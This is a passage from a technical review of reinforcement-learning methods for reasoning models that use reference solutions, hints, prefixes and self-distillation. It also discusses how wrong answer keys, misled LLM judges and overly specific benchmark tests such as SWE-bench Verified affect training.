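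LUFFY's results depend heavily on the model. In tests by Liao and colleagues, it brought Qwen2.5-7B to 41.7%, just above GRPO's 41.1%, but left the other two models worse than before training. Qu and colleagues couldn't get it to train stably on human solutions to their hard problems.

### Openings and hints

In POPE, the policy reads the opening of a human solution and continues from there. Before training, Qu and colleagues try openings of several lengths on each problem and keep the shortest from which the original model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the hard prompts include the opening, and the rest contain only the problem. The policy is trained only on the continuation it writes, not on the human text.

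*BREAD* (2025), an earlier method, splits an expert solution into steps. When the policy's own attempts fail, it starts new attempts partway through the expert solution. For the counting problem, the opening might be "There are 500 multiples of 2 and 200 multiples of 5", and the policy would still have to identify the overlap and finish the calculation.

Liao and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses hints instead. The policy itself reads the reference solution and writes a short plan from it, such as "Count the numbers to exclude, and correct for any counted twice." It then attempts the problem with the plan in its prompt. Hints come in three strengths. The trainer starts without a hint and moves up one level each time all the attempts fail, so a problem the policy can already solve never gets a hint.

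A useful hint produces groups that contain both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts is mixed is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 8% when the success rate p is 0.01, 99% when p is 0.5, and 8% again when p is 0.99. A hint that gives away the answer therefore helps GRPO no more than no hint. The right hint strength also changes as the policy improves, so SAGE keeps writing new hints. In a separate test on 4,500 very hard problems, using fresh hints from the current policy scored 2.0 points higher than using ten hints per problem written before training.

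SAGE's average score on the six mathematics tests was higher than GRPO's by 2.0 points for the Llama model, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. These gains are small, and Liao and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best test scores from each run, which inflates every method's results. SAGE also took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO, and they did not run GRPO for the same length of time. A faster version, which sets the hint strength from the policy's success in the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and scored between 0.2 and 1.1 points higher. Hints from a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, did no better than GRPO without hints, perhaps because they revealed too much.

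### Guided solutions before reinforcement learning

Guidance can also come before reinforcement learning begins. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) show the model the first 80% of the sentences of a human solution, which usually leaves out the final answer, and tell it to derive its own solution. Their method, ReGFT, then fine-tunes the model on the correct solutions it wrote to hard problems, both with and without this help. STaR did something similar with only the final answer as a hint.

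Wu and colleagues tested the guidance on 4,428 olympiad-level problems, with 64 attempts at each. Guided attempts solved about 259 problems (5.85% of the total) that ordinary attempts never solved. But ordinary attempts solved another 3.61% that guided attempts missed, so guidance raised the share of problems solved only from 68.58% to 70.82%. Some of the 5.85% must be luck, because a second set of 64 ordinary attempts would also have solved a few new problems. More surprisingly, nearly 30% of the problems remained unsolved even when the model could see most of the solution. Wu and colleagues attribute this to solutions that rely on mathematics the model doesn't understand, and to a rule-based verifier that can't grade proofs.

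The later training results favour ReGFT, but not by much. With 64 attempts per training problem, reinforcement learning from the original model reached 67.1% on AIME 2024, 60.5% on AIME 2025 and 39.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of 100 problems. Starting from the ReGFT model, it reached 70.0%, 61.6% and 40.3%. Starting from a model fine-tuned only on its own unaided solutions, it reached 68.3%, 60.8% and 38.3%, so the reference accounts for about one or two points. Raising the number of attempts from 16 to 64 without ReGFT added between 3.7 and 6.2 points. ReGFT's lead on AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME persisted as Wu and colleagues allowed more attempts per test problem, while the benefit of fine-tuning on unaided solutions faded. This is a better argument for ReGFT, because it suggests that ReGFT widened the range of problems the model could solve.

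### The best length for an opening

POPE shows the policy the shortest opening of the reference that works, and ReGFT shows nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues derive a rule for choosing between these extremes. In their method, Adaptive Reference Guidance (ARG), the policy continues from an opening, or prefix, of the reference. If the result is correct, the policy trains on it; otherwise, it trains on the complete reference. Either way the training text is correct, so the remaining question is how closely it resembles what the policy would write.

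The ideal training texts would be the policy's own correct attempts at the bare problem, in the proportions in which it would produce them. Wang and colleagues measure the KL divergence from the texts that a prefix actually yields to this ideal. For one continuation, they prove that

distance = log(p / π(r)) − d · S + (1 − d) · log(1 − d)

Here p is the policy's chance of solving the problem without a prefix, π(r) is its chance of writing the reference word for word, and d is the chance that its continuation is correct and differs from the reference. S is the surprisal of the hidden remainder, the negative logarithm of the policy's probability of writing exactly that text after the prefix. The first term is the distance for plain imitation of the reference, which doesn't depend on the prefix, and the last term always lies between −0.37 and 0. The best prefix is therefore roughly the one with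 the largest d × S.

A longer prefix usually raises d, because less work remains, but it lowers S, because less of the unfamiliar text is left to replace. The numbers below are invented for illustration. With p at 0.02, plain imitation would have a distance of 36.1.

| Share of reference shown | d | S | d × S | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 | 35.3 |
| Half | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
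| Three quarters | 0.45 | 10 | 4.5 | 31.3 |

Showing half of the solution works best. Showing three quarters succeeds almost twice as often, but the extra successes don't make up for how much of each text still comes from the reference. Even the best prefix removes only about a seventh of the distance here, because three in four continuations fail and the trainer uses the reference instead. More tries help a great deal. With eight continuations from the same prefix, the chance of at least one success is about 15% with no prefix, 90% with half and 99% with three quarters. Multiplying these by S gives roughly 6, 18 and 10, so showing half is best by a wider margin.

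The formula of Liao and colleagues favours a success rate near 50%, which would instead mean using the three-quarter prefix. The two rules differ because the methods train on different text. In SAGE, the hint stays in the prompt and the policy never learns to write it, so unfamiliar wording in the hint does little harm. ARG trains the policy to produce the whole text, including the prefix, from the problem alone, so every sentence taken from the reference solution does some harm.

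Measuring d for every prefix of every problem would take far too many attempts, so ARG learns one set of probabilities for three options, which leave all, half or a quarter of the reference's surprisal to the policy. When a continuation succeeds, its option gets a score equal to the share of the surprisal the continuation replaced. When it fails, the option gets 0. Near the end of training with Qwen3-8B, continuations succeeded 43.8% of the time with a quarter left and 23.7% with half left, but leaving half had the higher average score, 0.099 against 0.080. ARG had by then shifted towards leaving half, giving the policy less help as it improved.

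Wang and colleagues used ARG only for groups in which every attempt failed. They generated eight continuations for each group and replaced up to four of the failed attempts with correct continuations. At most one of the inserted continuations could come from a non-empty prefix. The table gives pass@12 in percent, averaged over five competition tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
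| GRPO | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| SAGE | 62.7 | 66.0 |
| LUFFY | 64.7 | 67.3 |
| BREAD | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| ARG | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| Reference inserted in all-failure groups | 56.7 | not tested |
| Eight more unaided attempts (resampling) | 60.0 | not tested |

The five tests together have about 150 problems, so ARG's 3.3-point lead over GRPO on the smaller model amounts to five problems, and its lead over BREAD to one. On the larger model, ARG leads GRPO by eleven problems. Each figure comes from a single training run. Resampling only adds correct attempts that the policy wrote itself, yet it scored six problems below GRPO, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance.

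The comparison with bare insertion is more convincing. Insertion trailed ARG by 16 problems and averaged 28.4% accuracy per attempt, compared with 41.1% for ARG. This fits the theorem, but LUFFY also inserts references and did much better, so the details of the insertion must matter. Without surprisal weighting, ARG scored 63.3% on the smaller model and 64.0% on the larger, which supports the claim that success alone is a poor guide to prefix length. However, all the references came from DeepSeek-R1, and human solutions would be less familiar to the policy.

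### From the guided problem to the bare one

A policy that trains with the opening of a reference solution could come to depend on it. To try to prevent this, POPE trains on an equal mixture of problems with and without the opening. Qu and colleagues tested the trained models only on problems without it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
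|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with openings | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard, with openings, and 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

The skill transfers to the bare versions, and the openings prevent most of the damage from adding easy problems. But the hard problems in the table are the training problems themselves, so some of the improvement could come from remembering particular answers or methods. Qu and colleagues had also selected problems that the original model failed in all 128 attempts, but it still solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts, so a few were easier than intended. AIME and HMMT are better tests of general skill. On both, the openings clearly helped when the policy trained only on hard problems. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, the openings made no difference on AIME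 and added 3.4 points on HMMT.

Qu and colleagues explain the transfer as follows. When the policy sees the opening, it learns how to finish from a promising intermediate point. Without the opening, it then only has to reach such a point, rather than find the entire solution by luck. It can do this because models that reason at length tend to go back over earlier steps. Given the two counts of multiples, for example, the policy may derive them again in its own words before it accounts for the overlap. If the attempt succeeds, the optimiser reinforces this derivation along with the rest, and the policy becomes more likely to produce it without the opening.

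They tested this explanation by telling the policy not to repeat, paraphrase or mention anything in the opening. The policy then solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the unguided ones, as the explanation predicts. The instruction may have changed the policy's reasoning in other ways too, but it is hard to explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions if guided practice simply made the policy better at everything.

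Liao and colleagues found another way transfer can fail. SAGE normally keeps the hint in the prompt when it updates the policy. They also tried generating attempts with the hint and then updating the policy as if it had written them without one. Average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%, even though this seems a more direct way to teach the policy to solve the bare problem. The policy was learning to write solutions that followed a plan no longer in its prompt. ARG also trains on the bare problem, but its training text includes the borrowed prefix, so the solution is at least complete.

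Both kinds of guidance depend on the model understanding the text it is given. Qu and colleagues expect solution openings to fail on problems that require knowledge the model lacks. They suggest that training may then have to take its targets from the solution, despite the risk of memorisation.

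## Can a copy of the model that has seen the solution teach one that has not?

A policy that trains with part of a solution in its prompt later has to manage without it. On-policy self-distillation avoids this change by giving the solution only to a teacher, which is a copy of the same model. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the method for mathematics. It has four steps:

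1. The policy, here called the student, writes an attempt from the problem alone.
2. The trainer gives the teacher the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, followed by the student's attempt as if the teacher had written it.
3. At each point in the attempt, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token. The teacher writes nothing, so one pass over the text is enough.
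4. The optimiser moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which stay fixed.

The loss is the average KL divergence between the two over the T tokens of the attempt:

loss = (1/T) · Σ_t KL(teacher_t ‖ student_t)

Here teacher_t is the distribution over the next token given the problem, the solution and the attempt so far, and student_t is the same distribution computed without the solution.

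Suppose an attempt at the counting problem has reached "1000 − 500 − 200". To keep the arithmetic short, treat "+ 100" as one token and "= 300" as the only alternative. The teacher gives "+ 100" a probability of 0.95, and the student gives it 0.30. Then

KL = 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.70) = 1.095 − 0.132 ≈ 0.96 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Where the two copies agree, as they probably do in the middle of "1000", the divergence is close to zero. Most of the correction therefore falls on the place where the attempt is about to go wrong. Unlike a right-or-wrong reward, this signal doesn't vanish when every attempt fails.

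The order of the two distributions matters. With the teacher first, the student is penalized heavily for giving low probability to any output that is likely under the teacher, whereas with the student first, it can concentrate on one of those outputs and leave out the rest. Zhao and colleagues tried both orders on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that scored 36.7% on AIME 2025 before training. After 50 steps, it scored 43.9% with the teacher first and 37.5% with the student first.

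They also cap how much each possible token can add to the loss, because the teacher's and student's probabilities differed more on connecting words than on numbers and operators, so connecting words dominated training. The cap prevented a collapse in accuracy, but it applies to numbers and operators too. Once a token's contribution exceeds the cap, a small change in the student's probability no longer changes the loss, so the token stops influencing the update. In the example, "+ 100" contributes 1.095, so a typical cap of 0.05 would remove its influence entirely.

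### Results against reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
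| 4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The gain on the smallest model is large. On the other two, self-distillation beats GRPO by less than a point, and only when each method is scored at its best checkpoint. Self-distillation also did about as well as GRPO in ExpRL's comparison. It has a clearer advantage in how much text it needs to generate. It used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000. The reduction in computation is smaller, since the teacher also has to process every attempt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites timings for the 8B model of 20.6 seconds per step for self-distillation and 11.2 for GRPO with an equal budget.

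### Feedback in place of a solution

The teacher can be given feedback on the model's attempt instead of a solution written in advance. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher whatever the environment returned after the attempt, such as an error message or a failed test, along with another attempt at the same problem if one succeeded. In one example, a model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the same model assigns a lower probability to the faulty part of the code and about the same probability to most of the rest.

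SDPO differs from the original method in two other ways. Its basic loss puts the student first in the divergence, though in practice the method uses a symmetric mixture of the two orders. Its teacher also changes during training, either as a slowly moving average of the student or as a blend of the student and the original model.

On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a well-tuned GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tested two models on four sciences and on tool use, where the environment returned only a score and the teacher relied on successful attempts. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. Much of that lead came from chemistry, where the Olmo3 model reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better version of GRPO. In biology,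 GRPO did better on both models. Without written feedback, SDPO shares GRPO's weakness on groups where every attempt fails, because the teacher then has no extra information. An error message can still help in that case. On programming problems where fewer than 3% of sets of 64 attempts by the original model included a solution, training on the feedback from a single problem found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

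*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the teacher write the attempts instead, and trains teacher and student together using one shared set of parameters. The teacher's part of the objective rewards successful attempts that the student would also be likely to write, and the student's part trains the model to produce the same attempts without the extra information. A weight, α, sets the balance between the two parts, and at α = 0 only the student's part remains. Because the parameters are shared, training the teacher can improve the student even without the student's part. The teacher has to stay close to the student because an attempt may make sense only with the extra information. Liao and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they removed the hint and trained a policy on solutions written with it.

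### Why models that reason at length can get worse

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and a direct mode. Zhao and colleagues had the student write its training attempts in direct mode and turned thinking on only for the tests. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, used thinking mode in both training and tests, and all five models they trained on mathematics got worse. Average scores on three competitions fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 63.5% to 57.8% for Qwen3-8B, while an OLMo model lost less than one percentage point.

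The loss appeared only when the models could write long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. With 32,000 or more, they gained less from the extra length than the originals did. The limit of 4,096 tokens on training attempts may have contributed, but it can't be the whole cause. Under the same limit, the 1.7B model improved to 39.2% when Qwen3-8B taught it without a solution, but scored only 35.0% when that teacher had the solution.

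Kaur and colleagues suggest that the teacher discourages search because it has no need to search. Suppose the student writes "500 multiples of 2, 200 multiples of 5. Wait, let me test this on the numbers up to 20." The check is useful if the student has forgotten that some numbers are multiples of both. But a teacher with the full solution in its prompt doesn't need the check, so it is unlikely to predict "Wait". If the teacher gives the word a probability of 0.02 and the student gives it 0.20, training makes the student less likely to write it, even though the student doesn't have the solution that made the check unnecessary for the teacher.

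Several measurements fit this account. Putting the solution in the teacher's prompt reduced the share of positions at which it gave several continuations a substantial probability from about 8.3% to 3.5%. In one attempt that later reached the right answer, the teacher gave the word "but", which began a correction, a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. Students of the 8B teacher wrote "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens when the teacher had the solution and 3.79 times when it didn't. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also reports that the method can suppress expressions of uncertainty.

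None of this proves that the missing words caused the drop in accuracy, as Kaur and colleagues acknowledge. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), Zhang, Chow and colleagues removed the training loss at words such as "wait" and "but". The student used them about as often as before, and its accuracy didn't improve. But they ran this test on short, direct attempts, where self-distillation was doing no harm. They also found that the words were suppressed in both modes, so the suppression is a poor explanation for why only one mode suffers.

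The difference between the modes looks reliable. Zhang and colleagues kept the problems, references and teacher the same and changed only how the student wrote its training attempts. After 50 steps, training on direct attempts had improved Qwen3-1.7B, while training on long thinking attempts had made it worse. The same happened with SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. However, the loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which is a smaller share of a long attempt, and this may explain part of the difference.

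A version of this problem came up earlier in robotics. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes a self-driving car trained by a teacher that had the exact layout of the road. The student had only a camera, but it could work out the layout from the picture. In the counting problem, the student can likewise work out that it must add 100, but not that its answer is safe to leave unchecked.

### Does the student need the right solution?

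If the teacher and student start as the same model, in the same mode and with the same prompt, their probabilities are identical and the loss is zero. Adding a solution to the teacher's prompt makes the probabilities differ, which gives the student something to learn from, but so does turning on the teacher's thinking mode, as Zhao and colleagues did. Their gains could therefore come from teaching the direct mode to behave more like the thinking mode, with little help from the solution.

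Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, separated the two. Their students worked in direct mode in both training and testing. They compared a thinking teacher that was given the correct solution with one that was given no solution. They also compared a direct teacher that was given the correct solution with one that was given the solution to a different problem, which puts similar text in the prompt but contains nothing about the problem being solved. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests after training on mathematics.

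| Model | Before training | Thinking teacher, correct solution | Thinking teacher, no solution | Direct teacher, correct solution | Direct teacher, other problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 35.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| 4B | 35.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 44.5 |
| 1.7B | 25.3 | 36.1 | 32.0 | 24.4 | 34.3 |

With a thinking teacher, the solution helped the smaller models but not the 8B model. When the models were trained on science questions instead, the solution didn't help at any size, and the 1.7B model did better without it.

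The surprising results in the last two columns are poor evidence that the wrong solution is better in normal use, although *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) also found that another problem's solution can work as well as the right one, or better. Shrestha and Tessier set the cap extremely low in these runs, at 0.0000001, so almost none of the tokens that the teacher favours more than the student does can influence the update. Tokens that the student favours more contribute negative amounts, which the cap doesn't limit, and the student reduces the loss by favouring them even more. Training may largely have strengthened the student's existing preferences. This would fit the sharp fall in the variety of its output, which was nearly the same with either solution. The comparison with the original models is also unfair, because only the students of direct teachers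 were tested with a penalty on repeated words.

Zhang and colleagues used a thinking teacher and a cap of 0.05, and got the opposite result. Replacing a polished solution with one of similar length from another problem lowered the score by 1.95 points, and making the same swap with a list of key steps lowered it by 2.15. Each comparison used only one training run, but both differences remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The content of a reference therefore affects how much the student improves, even if much of the improvement would happen without it.

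### How much should the teacher see?

Showing the teacher the complete solution has been the default since the original method, and *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that later work adopted it without justification. A full solution contains more reasoning than a bare answer and often states the result more clearly. To vary only the reasoning, Zhang and colleagues wrote six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 problems, with the same final answer in all six. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen3-1.7B gained over its original score on 384 new problems, with thinking on, after 100 training steps.

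| What the teacher sees besides the problem | Average length in tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| Answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| Central idea | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| Full reasoning of a stronger model | 4,916 | 2.38 |

Training without a reference produced more than half of even the largest gain. The polished solution added another 1.30 points (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this isn't significant after accounting for all six comparisons. The full reasoning is nine times as long and did no better. Cutting it down to its opening, without the answer, made no clear difference. At step 50, SmolLM3-3B scored 2.0 points higher with the full reasoning than with no reference, but by step 100 it had fallen below its original score in both cases.

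Bare answers have a worse reputation than these figures support. *One Symptom, Three Levers* rates them poorly because the student can't reconstruct an answer it hasn't derived. It cites an experiment in which a weaker model taught by a stronger one scored 59.5% with answers, 63.0% with no extra information and 71.3% with hints about the steps. The evidence from self-distillation is more favorable to answers. Kaur and colleagues found that answers damaged long reasoning less than full solutions did. Shrestha and Tessier, with a direct teacher, measured 66.7% on AIME 2024 with answers and 61.1% with full solutions, a difference that could be chance. Their abstract hints scored only 31.1%, though the very low cap makes that figure hard to interpret too.

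A reference that follows the student's attempt may be more useful than any fixed text. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes work by Kara and Ersoy, who had a critic model copy the correct steps of each attempt word for word and rewrite only the wrong ones. For the flawed attempt at the counting problem, the teacher would see both subtractions as the student wrote them, followed by the missing correction. Giving the teacher this critique beat giving it the ordinary reference solution by 5.27 points. The ordinary solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the attempt, even at correct steps, while the critique changed them mainly at the mistakes. However, the method needs a critic that can find those mistakes.

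Using one of the student's own successes as the reference avoids unfamiliar wording, but it can make the student's solutions less varied. If six of eight correct attempts at the counting problem subtract multiples and two use last digits, a teacher given one at random will see subtraction three times out of four, and training will make subtraction even more common. In an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, described in the same review, this kind of training raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%.

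## What happens when the reference is wrong, or is only one of several right solutions?

Most experiments so far use the reference without checking that it is correct. But the people and models that write references make mistakes, probably most often on the hard problems that strong models need for training.

FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, shows how long such mistakes can survive. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched it, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* described a corrected version that addressed errors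 in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

The 42% includes any faulty problem statements as well as wrong answers, so the share of wrong answers may be much lower. FrontierMath is a test rather than a training set, but specialists had reviewed every problem before the launch, and few training sets are reviewed that thoroughly.

Errors are also common in more routine material. BIRD is a dataset for training models to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%).

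### Judges with a false solution

A language model might detect that its answer key is wrong, which a rule-based verifier can't do. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from school examinations and university textbooks. Three people marked the answers. Five newer models then marked them without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a deliberately false one. The false solutions contained errors such as a reversed sign, a doubled number or a result ten times too large.

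The table shows the judges' average error as a percentage of the available marks, followed by their rank agreement with the human marks. Rank agreement is 1 when both put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Judge | Error, no solution | Error, correct solution | Error, false solution | Rank agreement, no solution | Rank agreement, correct solution | Rank agreement, false solution |
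|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 24.9 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2 | 7.0 | 21.6 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 36.9 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 38.4 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Mean of all five marks | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.6 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Every judge did far worse with a false solution than with none. In many of the largest errors, judges gave correct answers almost no marks because they differed from the false solution. On the 652 answers that the human markers gave full marks, the judges' average errors were about 4% to 12% with the correct solution or none, and 29% to 60% with a false one. This is partly because the instructions required the judges to compare each answer strictly with the solution. The judges also had to give a mark without writing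 out any reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues stress that the judges could still rank the answers fairly well. This offers limited reassurance for training, because the ranking included only one answer per question. It therefore compares answers to different questions, while GRPO compares attempts at the same question. If the false solution to the counting problem gives 300, a judge that follows it will rank attempts that fail to account for the overlap above correct ones, however well it ranks answers across a whole exam. ExpRL's judge became useless in mathematics when its reference came from another problem. A reference that is almost right could be worse, since it can make the judge favor a particular mistake.

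### Training on corrupted answers

A wrong key does more damage if the policy sometimes gives the same wrong answer. Suppose two of eight attempts at the counting problem reach the correct answer, 400, five reach 300, and one reaches some other number. If a typo makes the key 417, no attempt matches, and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the key is 300 because its author forgot the overlap, the five attempts with that mistake each get an advantage of +0.77, and the two correct attempts each get −1.29.

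Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the more harmful kind of error in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They usually trained on 2,048 problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. For some of these, they replaced the key with the model's most common wrong answer. With 30% of the keys wrong, most models did nearly as well as with clean keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. But Llama models did worse in those subjects once half the keys were wrong, as did Qwen models on less familiar problems about graphs.

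The roughly 600 correct keys that remained help explain the result at 70%. In the same study, Qwen models learned nearly as much mathematics from eight problems with correct keys as from 2,048. It is more surprising that over 1,400 wrong keys did so little harm. In mathematics, the Llama model's training reward rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, which suggests that it learned wrong answers as easily as right ones.

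Zhu and Kang dispute an even stronger claim from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), that a Qwen model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5 points on MATH-500 of one trained on correct answers. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the verifier had failed to match two notations for the same answer. With help from GPT-5 Pro and another language model, they removed 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

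After training on this cleaned-up set of errors, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so most of its gain probably came from learning to format its answers. Given several attempts per problem, it solved up to 6.1 points fewer problems than the original model. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answer keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Five modified versions of GRPO, some of them designed to resist noise, gave no consistent improvement when half the keys were wrong.

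Random answer keys did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the original model's. This is puzzling, because most groups should then contain only failures. One possible explanation is that GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage. A single accidental match among 16 attempts gets an advantage of +3.87, so a few lucky guesses could have a large influence.

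The two studies differ more in how they describe their measurements than in the measurements themselves. Zhu and Kang treat a loss of 1.5 points at 10% corruption as a measurable penalty, but it could also be described as staying close to the clean result. At 50% corruption, both studies found substantial harm in at least some settings. The choice of model also matters a great deal. Corruption did the least harm to Qwen models in subjects where they were already strong.

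The SQL experiment is more informative about ordinary mistakes, because people had made the errors by accident. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 original examples and on the corrected ones. The grader ran the model's query and the reference query and compared their results. On a separately corrected test, models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. Errors in the references therefore hurt even large models, at least when most of the references were wrong.

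### Right solutions that differ from the reference

An answer key accepts the last-digit solution to the counting problem, but a judge that checks for the reference's steps may not. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but six subtract multiples, as the reference does, and two count last digits. If the judge gives the first six full credit and the other two 0.25, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, and the policy learns to avoid a valid method. An answer key would have given all eight the same reward, so these attempts would not have changed the policy.

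Tests written for one particular solution to a programming task can have the same fault. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a problem reported and fixed in a public Python project. A model sees the report and the code, and its fix has to pass tests that came with the original human fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had faults in their tests or descriptions serious enough to make many correct fixes fail.

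In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details specific to the original implementation. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which wasn't in the task description, so a working fix with a differently named function failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. In one of these tasks, the original fix solved three problems but the description covered only one, so models often solved that one and failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% had other faults.

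The audit concentrated on tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not represent the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. That is still high, given that three experts had already screened each task for these same problems. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended instead, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

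Overly specific tests also favour a model that has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. Using such tests as a reward could reinforce memorisation of the reference at the expense of solving the problem.

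Telling judges to accept other valid routes does not always stop them from rejecting correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues included this instruction with the correct solution, yet all five judges gave no marks to 12 answers that human markers considered fully correct, up from nine without a solution. In one case, the judges rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook had rounded the answer to 9.4. They also rejected reasonable estimates of how many books a library could hold. No comparison left the instruction out, so it may have prevented some further errors.

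Showing the five judges the correct solution helped them reject wrong answers. The number of worthless answers that all five gave full marks fell from 13 to 2. But for fully correct answers, the error of their average mark was slightly higher with the solution (8.4%) than without it (7.9%), so the improvement came entirely from answers that deserved less than full marks.

Another remedy is to collect several references. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and found that the original key was incomplete for 9.0% of the problems in their disputed dataset. Accepting any answer on the list would avoid rejecting valid answers that the key omits, if the list is right. Using several references has so far helped only a little, both for the grader that Mahdavi and colleagues gave a choice of solutions and for the policy that Zhou and colleagues trained with equivalent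 answers. Extra references may help more where valid solutions differ more widely, but these experiments don't test that.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

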